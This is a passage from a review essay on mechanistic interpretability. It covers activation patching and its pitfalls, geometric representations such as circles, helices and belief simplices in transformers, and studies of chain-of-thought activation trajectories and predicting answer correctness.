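Wurgaft and colleagues suggest a different limit, fitting the manifold to the network's natural activations before testing its effect on behaviour. This rules out maps invented only to produce the right answers.

The linear restriction is not a drawback for the reversal task, because the geometric claim is about straight directions. But a linear search can still overfit, since even one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space has 4,095 free parameters. Sutter and colleagues' experiment suggests running the same search on a model with random weights as a control. If the search does almost as well there, we can infer little about the trained model from a high score.

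### Activations outside the normal range

Patching can also create combinations of activity that no input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of natural activations that fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from a point at (*r*, 0) and the second from a point at (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, *r*√2 from its centre. They found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produced activity that differed measurably from natural activity, even when the patched model behaved as predicted.

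Departures from the network's normal activations are harmless if they lie in a direction that later weights send to zero. Harmful departures activate dormant pathways, which can make a false hypothesis look correct or change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

Grant and colleagues' remedy is a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, it reduced departures from natural activations without lowering the intervention's accuracy. They call this an initial step. The result also partly answers their own objection, because the accuracy in that experiment evidently did not depend on the unnatural activity.

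Researchers can also measure how far a patched activation departs from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a normal distribution to a component's ordinary activations and flags any patched activation more than 2 units from the mean, with distance scaled by their natural spread. That cutoff suits a single coordinate, but in *d* dimensions ordinary activations typically lie about √*d* units from the mean, or 64 units when *d* is 4,096. The cutoff should therefore come from held-out natural activations.

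### The missing test: swapping the context

A subspace swap could test whether a model uses its context direction when it answers, which Zeng and Wang's training experiments can't test. The problems above suggest how to design the swap.

The experimenter writes the prompts, so they can be nearly identical. Two prompts can share a session in which context 1 has been in force for a while, then end with one more line for "baf". In the first version, the correct response to "baf" is left, as before, and in the second it is right. With the rewards assigned earlier, "baf" earns 25 dollars under both rules, so the two prompts differ by a single word. The experimenter then presents "teq". A model that infers the context from the "baf" line will answer left after the first version and right after the second.

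The test would run as follows:

1. Find the context direction from "baf" and "zir" alone. Subtract each word's centroid in context 1 from its centroid in context 2, and average the two differences.
2. Run the model on "teq" in context 1 and replace only the coordinate along this direction with its value from "teq" in context 2.
3. Check whether the answer changes from left to right.
4. Do the same for "dru", whose answer should change from right to left.
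5. Repeat in both directions, with new sessions and new words.

Averaging over "baf" and "zir" matters because changing the context also changes the correct response. The correct response changes from left to right for "baf" and from right to left for "zir", so any response component that is the same size for both cancels out of the average.

Swapping the coordinate between two trials with the same word doesn't show whether the swap transferred the context or the response, because either would reverse the answer. Taking the coordinate from a trial with a different word separates the two possibilities. In the table below, the model is answering "teq" in context 1, where its normal answer is left.

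| Source of the coordinate | Model's answer on the source trial | Predicted answer if the swap transfers context | Predicted answer if it transfers the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "teq", context 2 | right | right | right |
| "dru", context 2 | left | right | left |
| "dru", context 1 | right | left | right |

The second row is the most telling. The model answers left on both trials, yet transferring the context should make it answer right.

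*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* uses a similar design for names and roles. It subtracts a name's activations in one role from its activations in another to cancel out the name, then uses the difference to swap the roles of two entities in another prompt.

The experiment needs controls for both the size and the direction of the change. Swapping along as many random directions as the context subspace has dimensions is too weak a control. A random direction is usually almost orthogonal to the difference between two activations, so the swap would barely change anything. The experimenter should scale the random changes to the same length as the context swap, and also draw some of them from the directions in which the model's activity normally varies.

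Unrelated behaviour should stay the same. For example, the model should still be able to name the current word. A finer check is to make the same swap just before the model predicts the reward. The predicted reward for "Teq" should not change, because it earns 5 dollars in both contexts, but the predicted reward for "Dru" should rise, because it earns 5 dollars in context 1 and 25 in context 2.

The swap has to be made in a layer after the model has represented the context but before it has determined its response. The top third of the layers, where Zeng and Wang found the largest differences, may be too late. After an early swap, later attention heads can read the last line of the prompt again and restore the original context. If a swap in one layer has no effect, the experimenter should repeat it in every later layer before concluding that the model doesn't use the direction.

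Even if every answer changes as predicted, the context directions may not be parallel. In the "separate codes" column of the first table of coordinates, adding A's context shift, (0, 2, 0), to B in context 1 gives (3, 2, 0). A later stage that adds the last two coordinates would get 2, the correct value for context 2, so B's answer would change even though A's and B's context directions are orthogonal.

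The two arrangements differ in where the patched activation ends up. B's natural activation in context 2 is (3, 0, 2), about 2.8 units from the patched one, whereas in the reusable code the patched activation would land exactly on B's natural activation. The check for unnatural activity can therefore also test the geometry. If the answers change and the patched activations land close to the natural ones for the same word in the other context, the model is using a direction that the words share.

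The same swap could help explain why some models failed to infer even though they had a context direction that transferred between words. We could take a trial on which a model answered by the old rule after a switch, and set the context coordinate to its usual value for the new context. If the model then answers correctly, it could use the context but hadn't updated it after a single error. If it still answers by the old rule, and the swap works on other trials, the problem is how it combines the context with the word.

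## Cases where geometry has been traced to an algorithm

The context swap described above would show whether a model uses its context direction, but not how the model works out the context or combines it with the word. For a few simpler tasks, researchers have identified more of the mechanism, including the shape the activations form, at least some of the weights that produce and use it, and the mistakes the network should make as a result.

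### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and then analyzed its weights. The embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, arranges the numbers around circles, and the rest of the network adds them by rotation.

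On a clock face, the number *n* sits at an angle of 30*n* degrees. So 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. A network has the coordinates but not the angles, so it needs two identities from trigonometry:

- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5
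- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The output weights then give each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(60° − 30°*c*). The correct answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

If all 113 numbers were spaced evenly in order around one circle, consecutive numbers would be 3.2° apart, and the correct answer would score less than 0.002 higher than the numbers just above and below it. The trained network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the numbers just above and below it score about −2.

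Nanda and colleagues found the part of the network that computes the rotated position and the part that uses it. The activity of 433 of the 512 hidden neurons closely follows a formula that multiplies sines and cosines, and replacing those neurons with the formula raised the network's prediction error by only 3 percent. The weights from the hidden neurons to the output depend almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those directions halved the error, while removing them made the network perform worse than uniform guessing. This is evidence for the highest grade of claim described earlier, that identified parts explain the behaviour.

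The network also had a working mechanism before its performance on new sums improved. It memorized its training examples in about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circles contributed more and more to its answers, but its error on new sums stayed high until training began to remove the memorized answers. A language model that fails to make an inference could likewise contain a usable mechanism that something else overrides.

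Training can build the parts of a network in a different order from the one in which the network uses them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that studies of modular addition typically find the last layer visibly organized before the embeddings settle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circles to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which chance differences in the starting weights favour some features over others. Two networks can therefore learn different circles and still add in the same way.

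### One circle, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs, and the researchers concluded that it adds by rotation, which they call the Clock algorithm. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention could only add the vectors for the two numbers. They concluded that it uses a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

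The Pizza algorithm starts from the average of the two points, which usually lies inside the circle. Here is how it works on a clock face:

| Sum | Correct answer | Angle of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 30° | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 2 | 30° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 9 + 3 | 0 | none | 0 |

Pairs with the same answer have averages on the same line through the centre, sometimes at opposite ends. Doubling the angle gives the answer's position, since 2 × 30° and 2 × 210° both come to 60° on a circle. To treat both ends of the line the same way, the network needs an absolute value, which units that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute.

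Averaging, unlike the Clock algorithm, should produce an error in the last two rows. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to its centre, so 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 give the same point even though their answers differ.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting all but one circle from the embeddings. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza network's overall accuracy was 32.8 percent with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, because inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

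The circle in the embeddings therefore doesn't determine the algorithm, or even which sums a network will get wrong. A score computed on the embeddings alone could be the same for both networks.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two networks differ. They examined the models Zhong and colleagues had trained and hundreds of new ones, grouping the neurons by the circle they respond to. In both types of network, the summed inputs to each group filled a disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

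If this is right, Zhong and colleagues misidentified one of their networks. Even so, the circle alone would not identify the algorithm, since rotation would still be a valid way to use it. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, also formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps the two angles separate.

How similar the networks look also depends on the level of description. In Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, but it did so much less in their Clock network. At a more abstract level, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as approximations of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of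 3 when divided by 5. Each circle similarly narrows down the answer, and together they leave one candidate.

### Number helices in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also seem to represent numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. The activations for each number fit a straight line combined with four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix. The circle with period 10 puts 3, 13 and 23 in the same place, so in effect it stores the last digit.

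To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took the position the fitted helix assigns to a number and patched it into a run on a different sum. At the most effective layer, this added 7.2 to the output score of the answer that the patched-in number would give. Copying the real activation added 8.3, and a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix added only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, which rules out the explanation that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's directions did about as much damage as removing the layer's whole activation.

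They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token.
2. Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum.
3. Feed-forward blocks 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the answer.

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is off by exactly 10 in 74 percent of cases. The circles suggest why. Suppose the correct answer is 63, and each circle contributes the cosine of the angle between 63 and a candidate, with equal weight:

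| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 53 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 62 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 58 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The answer 53 is a much closer competitor than 62, although 62 is numerically nearer to the correct answer. GPT-J's actual output scores also rise and fall with a period of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether the model was instead forgetting to carry, which would make its answers 10 too low when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Such sums were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low, which is evidence against the carrying explanation but doesn't refute it.

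Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how blocks 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. They call the algorithm a Clock, but the evidence does not justify that name because Clock and Pizza differ at this step.

The account also fits some models and tasks better than others. Patching in the sum's helix had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, even though Llama got 98 percent of the sums right and GPT-J got 80.5 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. On three of five other tasks in GPT-J, including integer division, the helix preserved less of the useful information than the same number of principal components did.

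### Counting the characters in a line

The curvature itself matters in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model determines when to start a new line in text wrapped to a fixed width. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens so far and estimate how much room is left.

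Gurnee and colleagues found that the running count lies along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Each feature responds to a range of counts, much as place cells in the hippocampus respond to particular locations. Attention heads then "twist" the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line's width.

In a simplified version of the twist, the count and the width both lie on a circle, at 3.6° per character, and a head rotates the count forward by five characters before comparing the two. Its attention score is then the cosine of 3.6° × (count + 5 − width). For a width of 80, the score is 1 at 75 characters and 0.59 at 60, so a high score means that about five characters remain. The score is 0.95 at both 70 and 80 characters, so it doesn't distinguish ten remaining characters from none, but a second head with a different rotation could separate those cases.

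The curve is useful because attention compares vectors by their dot product. If position along a single direction encoded both quantities, their dot product would grow with the count and would not peak near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues also report causal interventions that support their account, and character sequences that disrupt the count.

Other models vary in how well they handle line breaks. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, reports that size alone does not determine this ability, so one can't assume that a larger model has a more accurate version of the same mechanism.

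### Beliefs as positions

In many inference tasks, unlike addition or character counting, the evidence leaves some uncertainty, so the network has to track probabilities. The standard example is a hidden Markov process, in which an unobserved state changes at random and influences the symbols that appear.

Suppose there are two contexts, and the process switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step. Context 1 produces the symbol *x* 80 percent of the time and *y* otherwise, and context 2 does the reverse. If *p* is the probability of context 1 before an *x* appears, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards as

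*p*′ = 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

Allowing for a possible switch before the next symbol turns this into 0.1 + 0.8*p*′. Starting from complete uncertainty, the belief in context 1 changes like this:

| Symbol | Before the symbol | After the symbol | After a possible switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| *x* | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| *y* | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

A belief about two contexts is a point on a line, and a belief about three is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that can occur may form a fractal within that triangle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the symbols of such processes. Using linear regression, they found the predicted arrangement of beliefs in the residual stream, including a fractal.

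This is a more demanding prediction than parallel coding directions, because the theory predicts the position of each history of symbols. But regression only shows that the belief is present. In the two-context example this shows very little, since the probability that *x* comes next is 0.2 + 0.6 times the belief, and any network that predicts well must encode that probability by its output. Regression is more informative for processes in which two different beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. Shai and colleagues included such a process.

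A test of use would set the belief coordinate to, say, 0.3 and check whether the network now gives *x* a probability of 0.38.

In the reversal task, a subject who knows both rules should jump from one end of the belief line to the other after a single unexpected outcome, because that outcome is impossible under the old rule. Adding some misleading feedback would produce intermediate beliefs, which could show whether the context direction encodes the probability of each rule or only which rule applies.

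The format of a belief matters more when a network tracks several hidden variables at once. A full belief about ten two-valued variables assigns a probability to each of 1,024 combinations, which takes 1,023 dimensions. If the variables are independent given the evidence, ten separate probabilities contain the same information. Shai and colleagues (2026) report in *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* that transformers trained on data from artificial processes tend to learn the compact version and represent the factors in orthogonal subspaces.

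Factoring loses information when the variables are linked. If two variables are either both 1 or both 2, with equal probability, then each taken separately has a probability of one half of being 1. Those separate probabilities would be the same if we knew only that each variable was 1 or 2.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) also uses tasks whose exact probabilities are known. One task hides a one-to-one matching between symbols and reveals it pair by pair. If eight possible partners remain for a symbol, each has a probability of 1/8, so the uncertainty is three bits. The paper's small transformers closely matched these probabilities. Their attention keys were nearly orthogonal, and their value vectors lay on a low-dimensional manifold ordered by the remaining uncertainty.

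Neither measurement alone explains the answer. The right angles between the keys may be arbitrary, like other angles inside an attention head. A position that encodes three bits of uncertainty doesn't identify the eight remaining partners.

### Stored ranks or reasoning steps

A belief direction and a helix help a network compute with quantities it can already represent, but with a chain of relations, the network may have to work through the steps. For example, if Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cam, then Ana is taller than Cam. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to make this inference. In geometric inference, earlier learning has placed the items in order along a direction, and the reasoner compares their positions. In algebraic inference, the reasoner goes through the given relations one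 at a time.

The two methods make opposite predictions about distance, the number of relations that separate the two items. Noise is more likely to swap neighbouring ranks than distant ones, whereas a longer chain offers more chances to slip. To put numbers on this, suppose each stored rank has noise with a standard deviation of one position, and each reasoning step succeeds 95 percent of the time, with a guess if any step fails:

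| Distance | Accuracy with stored ranks | Accuracy with reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 98% |
| 2 | 92% | 95% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 91% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 87% |

Russin and colleagues expected stored ranks to dominate for familiar items and step-by-step reasoning for new ones. In their first experiment, 40 people learned one ordering of seven pictures. When tested on those pictures without useful clues, they were more accurate when the pictures were farther apart in the ordering. When tested on new pictures with the relations on screen, they were slower and less accurate when the pictures were farther apart.

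In 15 of 18 language models, accuracy showed the same reversal, rising with distance for familiar items and falling with distance for new ones. The familiar items included countries ordered by population, and the new ones were people's names ordered by height, with the relations given in the prompt. Small transformers trained from scratch also showed the reversal, but this is less surprising because Russin and colleagues had trained them to write out reasoning steps.

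The two methods can also conflict. Models tended to do worse when the prompt reversed the real-world order than when it matched it. When models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy on the reversed problems improved in 98 of 110 combinations of model and item type.

To test the mechanisms, Russin and colleagues intervened on small transformers and on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. At every layer, they erased the direction that encodes an item's familiar rank. Separately, they ablated the attention heads that attended most to the relevant relations during reasoning, two in each small transformer and 32 of 4,096 in Qwen3-32B.

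| Intervention | Familiar items, answered directly | Relations in the prompt, answered after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the rank direction | Less accurate | Little change |
| Ablate the heads | Little change | Less accurate |

General damage would not produce this pattern, since each intervention spared what the other impaired. But erasing the rank direction removes the information about rank as well as its format, so it can't show that the ordered arrangement matters. The distance effect is some evidence that it does, because a table of memorized pairs would give no reason to expect distant pairs to be easier. One of the controls, a random direction, is a weak comparison, as it was for the context swap.

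Russin and colleagues also examined when each method develops. They trained small transformers on 100 orderings of the same items. When a few orderings made up most of the training, the networks did well on familiar orderings and poorly on new ones. When all orderings were equally common, the reverse happened. Networks trained on distributions between these extremes learned both methods. Stored geometry of this kind therefore seems to depend on repeated exposure to the same relations.

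The reversal task resembles the second situation more than the first, because its words are new and the evidence for a switch is in the prompt. Under Russin and colleagues' framework, we would expect the models to rely heavily on attention to the relevant lines and less on an arrangement learned in advance. The comparison is inexact, because Zeng and Wang's models wrote out no reasoning and getting from "baf" to "teq" takes only one step, so we can't check whether accuracy falls on longer chains.

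Qwen3-32B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-J, but the explanation of its behaviour is much less detailed. Russin and colleagues identify a direction and a set of heads, but not the weights that compare two ranks or the operations that combine two relations. Nanda and colleagues provided that level of detail for a one-layer network trained on one task, and they note that even this analysis took a great deal of manual work.

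## The geometry of chain-of-thought reasoning

The network that adds on a circle finishes its calculation in a single pass. In chain-of-thought reasoning, many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can use everything they have already written to produce each new token. Several studies from 2026 track the activations across this text and examine whether the path they take explains why some answers are right and others wrong.

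### Trajectories and their dimension

Researchers usually let the model write its full answer, then feed it the prompt and answer together and record the activation vectors. These match the vectors computed while the model was writing because a transformer's activations at each token don't depend on later text. The vectors from one layer, in order, form a trajectory. Some studies keep one vector per token, and others keep one per reasoning step.

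"Low-dimensional" can describe either the points along one trajectory or the points that many problems produce at the same stage. If every problem followed the same winding path, a single trajectory could span many dimensions, while the points at any one stage would span almost none.

A single trajectory can have a low estimated dimension even when it has no structure. The random walk described earlier had a participation ratio of 2.5. Its intrinsic dimension is about 2, because the walk takes about four times as many steps to get twice as far from any of its points.

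### Compression in strong and weak models alike

*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured trajectories in four families of open-weight models: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. In every model, the intrinsic dimension of the trajectories fell from layer to layer, often to below ten. But models with stronger compression did not consistently reason better, and some reasoned worse.

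If right and wrong answers both come from low-dimensional trajectories, we can't use low dimensionality to identify the right answers or explain why they are right. Compressing trajectories into few dimensions could still be necessary for reasoning. Ma and colleagues say it is, but all their models did this, so they couldn't observe whether reasoning fails without it.

They propose that reliable reasoning requires three conditions together:

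- The trajectory has a low intrinsic dimension, *D*.
- The trajectory spreads out enough within those few dimensions, which they measure as "information volume", *V*.
- The model's vocabulary embeddings, the fixed vectors it starts from for each token, have a high intrinsic dimension, *E*.

To test the third condition, they added question types one at a time, up to thirteen. The dimension of the trajectories grew more slowly in models with a higher *E*. They then combined the three quantities into one score per model, log(*E*) · *V* / exp(0.1*D*). The score's rank correlation with published results exceeded 0.9 on every benchmark they examined.

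The score may largely reflect model size. If a trajectory has variance *σ*² along each of *r* directions and none elsewhere, the definition of information volume reduces to

*V* = (*r*/2) log(1 + *dσ*²),

where *d* is the number of entries in the activation vector. A wider model therefore gets a higher *V* from the same spread. *E* also tends to be higher in wider models, because Ma and colleagues found it close to the full width. Wider models are usually larger, and larger models usually do better on benchmarks. The paper compares its score with simpler combinations of the same ingredients, but the comparison that matters here is with parameter count.

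One of the controls is also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues report that the compact structure disappeared when they shuffled the order of the tokens in each trajectory. But intrinsic dimension and information volume depend only on which points are in the set, so reordering the recorded vectors can't change either one. The control would make sense if they had run the shuffled text through the model again, but the Methods section doesn't describe this. Ma and colleagues do acknowledge that their score is correlational and doesn't establish a mechanism.

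Anderson's preprint *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that scale "crystallizes" legal reasoning, but its evidence is weaker. It compares two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The number of principal components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance was 501 in the smaller model and 274 in the larger one for legal problems, but 501 in both for mathematics. Anderson computed these numbers from the last token of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning. Three of the eight conditions also gave exactly 501, which looks more like a ceiling in the calculation than a measurement. The low values for programming, 115 and 92, came from only 164 problems, so they could not have exceeded 163.

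Anderson also reports a "universal" zigzag, in which successive movements from token to token have a mean cosine of about −0.4. Unrelated points would give nearly the same result. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are independent, the movements *h*₂ − *h*₁ and *h*₃ − *h*₂ share *h*₂ with opposite signs, so their expected cosine is about −0.5. A correlation of only 0.2 between neighbouring vectors, decaying geometrically over longer gaps, raises the expected cosine to about −0.4.

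### Separability just before use

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at when a piece of information becomes easy to read. Their main measure, manifold capacity, starts from the activation vectors that many problems produce at the same stage, divided into two groups, such as those where a given statement is true and those where it is false. One projects all the vectors onto a random subspace and checks whether a flat boundary through the origin still separates the groups. If *N*\* is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which it does, the capacity is

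*α* = 2/*N*\*,

where 2 is the number of groups.

*N*\* is the average squared length of a random Gaussian vector's projection onto a cone. To construct the cone, one reverses the sign of every vector in the "false" group, then takes all sums of the vectors from both groups with non-negative weights. A narrow cone means the groups are easy to separate. If all 256 sign-adjusted vectors point in the same direction, *N*\* is 1/2 and the capacity is 4. If they are all orthogonal to each other, *N*\* is 128 and the capacity is 0.016, even though a decoder fitted to all 256 would separate the two groups perfectly.

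In the main task, the open-weight model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluated logical expressions such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))". The longest had 31 operations, which the model solved one at a time in a fixed format. It got 99.2 percent of the 256 final answers right, compared with 59 percent when it had to answer immediately.

The capacity for each operation's result rose just before the model wrote it, fell quickly, and rose again, less sharply, when a later operation used it. A decoder could still read the result with over 90 percent accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model retains old results but makes them "ready" only when it uses them, which keeps the activity within about ten dimensions. They found the same pulses in capacity in two other models, and in a task that required checking a person's age, income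 and savings against eligibility rules.

The first rise would be expected in any model about to write "True" or "False", since the activations have to separate the two words before the output can. The second rise is more informative. To check whether the model was merely preparing to repeat the earlier results, Chun and colleagues instructed it to replace that line with asterisks, and the capacity still rose. But this test changes the prompt rather than the activations. They call the separability "functionally necessary" in one caption, but they did not remove it to see whether the answers got worse.

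Capacity can also fall without information becoming harder for the network to use. Suppose an old result keeps the same coordinate along a fixed direction while the next operation adds variation at right angles to that direction. The cone widens and capacity falls, but a later stage that reads the fixed direction receives the same signal.

The directions themselves are better evidence of organization. Whenever the model combined two earlier results, it encoded the left-hand result along much the same direction wherever the operation occurred in the expression. The direction for the right-hand result was similarly consistent. This is the kind of reusable code that the geometric claim describes, and it would let the same weights carry out every step. Swapping the coordinate along one of these directions would test whether the same weights actually do so.

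The pulse can't be used to tell good reasoning from bad either, because it also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which got every step of the eligibility task right on only 43.4 percent of problems. Capacity tended to be higher for steps that the Ministral model answered more accurately, but part of that relation results from how the activations were grouped. Chun and colleagues grouped them by the true result, so each error puts a vector in the wrong group and makes the groups harder to separate.

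### The same logic on different subjects

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, held the logical form of an argument fixed and varied its subject. GPT-5 wrote 2,430 arguments from 30 logical templates of 8 to 16 steps, covering 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Small Qwen and Llama models then read them. For each step, Zhou and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of its tokens, then compared arguments by these positions, by the change from one step to the next, and by curvature. The curvature at three successive points is 1/*R*, where *R* is the radius of the circle through them. These are the average similarities in Qwen3 0.6B:

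| What the arguments share | Position | Change between steps | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Logical form | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Logical form, with steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Subtracting one position from the next removes whatever stays constant through an argument, such as its language and much of its topic. What remains is more similar between arguments of the same form, and the other models showed nearly the same pattern. The effect is modest for the changes between steps, since a cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees.

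The shared component may reflect wording and sentence length rather than logic. Arguments from the same template probably use words such as "if", "not" and "therefore" at the same steps and have sentences of roughly similar length, and translation preserves much of this. Shuffling the steps doesn't rule out this explanation, because it breaks the match between corresponding sentences whatever they have in common. A more specific control would be to change one word so that a conclusion no longer follows, and check whether the trajectory changes more than it does after an equally small edit that keeps the argument valid.

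The models wrote nothing in this experiment, so it can't connect the geometry to accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines that connection in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Each model solved school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, writing its solutions under the headings "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. The researchers recorded the vector just before each heading.

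A linear decoder could distinguish the steps in all three models, and decoders trained on one model usually exceeded 90 percent accuracy on the others. The base model already has this structure, so the structure can't explain what reasoning training adds. Training mainly made the end of the reasoning recognizable in earlier layers.

Right and wrong solutions followed similar paths at first. In the instruction-trained model, the average distance between the first two recorded points was 170.1 for right solutions and 169.8 for wrong ones. From the last step to the answer marker, the average was 115.0 for right solutions and 101.6 for wrong ones. A classifier using these late activations predicted correctness with an ROC-AUC of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.63 with early activations. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong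 one, so 0.5 is chance.

Sun and colleagues call this prediction "mid-reasoning", but the classifier uses the vector taken just before the answer marker, after the model has written every step. They also argue that the path matters in addition to the endpoint. Their averages over three training runs don't support this, because the endpoint alone scored 0.859 and the late path 0.853.

Such a classifier could be tracking something simpler than the quality of the reasoning, such as length or confidence. Sun and colleagues handle length well. A classifier using only the number of steps scored 0.649, and theirs still scored 0.847 after they balanced the data by length. They partly addressed confidence with a classifier based on the model's output probabilities at the step boundaries, which scored 0.765. But confidence can carry more information than those few features capture. *Confidence Geometry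 Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a network on only the sequence of confidence values through an answer, and the network separated right answers from wrong ones on three benchmarks.

Detecting the signal may not require access to the activations. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) converted the written reasoning into vectors and measured how it moved towards one of the possible answers, which gave AUCs of 0.71 to 0.82 on multiple-choice questions.

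Difficulty is harder to exclude as an explanation, and Sun and colleagues did not match problems by difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of easy questions right and 30 percent of hard ones, with equally many of each. A classifier that detects only whether a question is hard would predict whether the model's answers are correct with an AUC of 0.81, without any information about the model's reasoning.

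This could account for much of the result in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), which predicted correctness from the first 20 percent of an answer with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.88 in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The study kept the test questions separate from the training questions, and limiting the input to 64 tokens made little difference, so answer length isn't the explanation. But it used only 86 questions, with three answers each, and for most questions the answers were all right or all wrong. In the smallest model, the AUC was 0.88 both after the first 20 percent of the answer and at the end.

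*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) deals with length and difficulty more directly. It estimates each problem's difficulty with a statistical model of test results and removes the part of each trajectory measure that answer length predicts. This correction changed the qualitative result. After it, reasoning models differed from ordinary ones in how geometry relates to difficulty, most clearly in competitive programming and less so in other subjects. The study does not test whether geometry predicts a correct answer.

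Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would hold difficulty fixed and show whether a classifier detects errors in general or only patterns specific to one dataset. The score of Sun and colleagues' classifier fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on harder mathematics problems and to 0.64 on MMLU. On GSM8K itself, it fell to 0.60 when the models could choose their own format.

### What steering adds

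Sun and colleagues also changed the activations, which could show that the trajectory affects the answer. They averaged the vectors from correct solutions at each step to get an "ideal" trajectory. When a new solution strayed too far from it, they moved the activation back towards the average.

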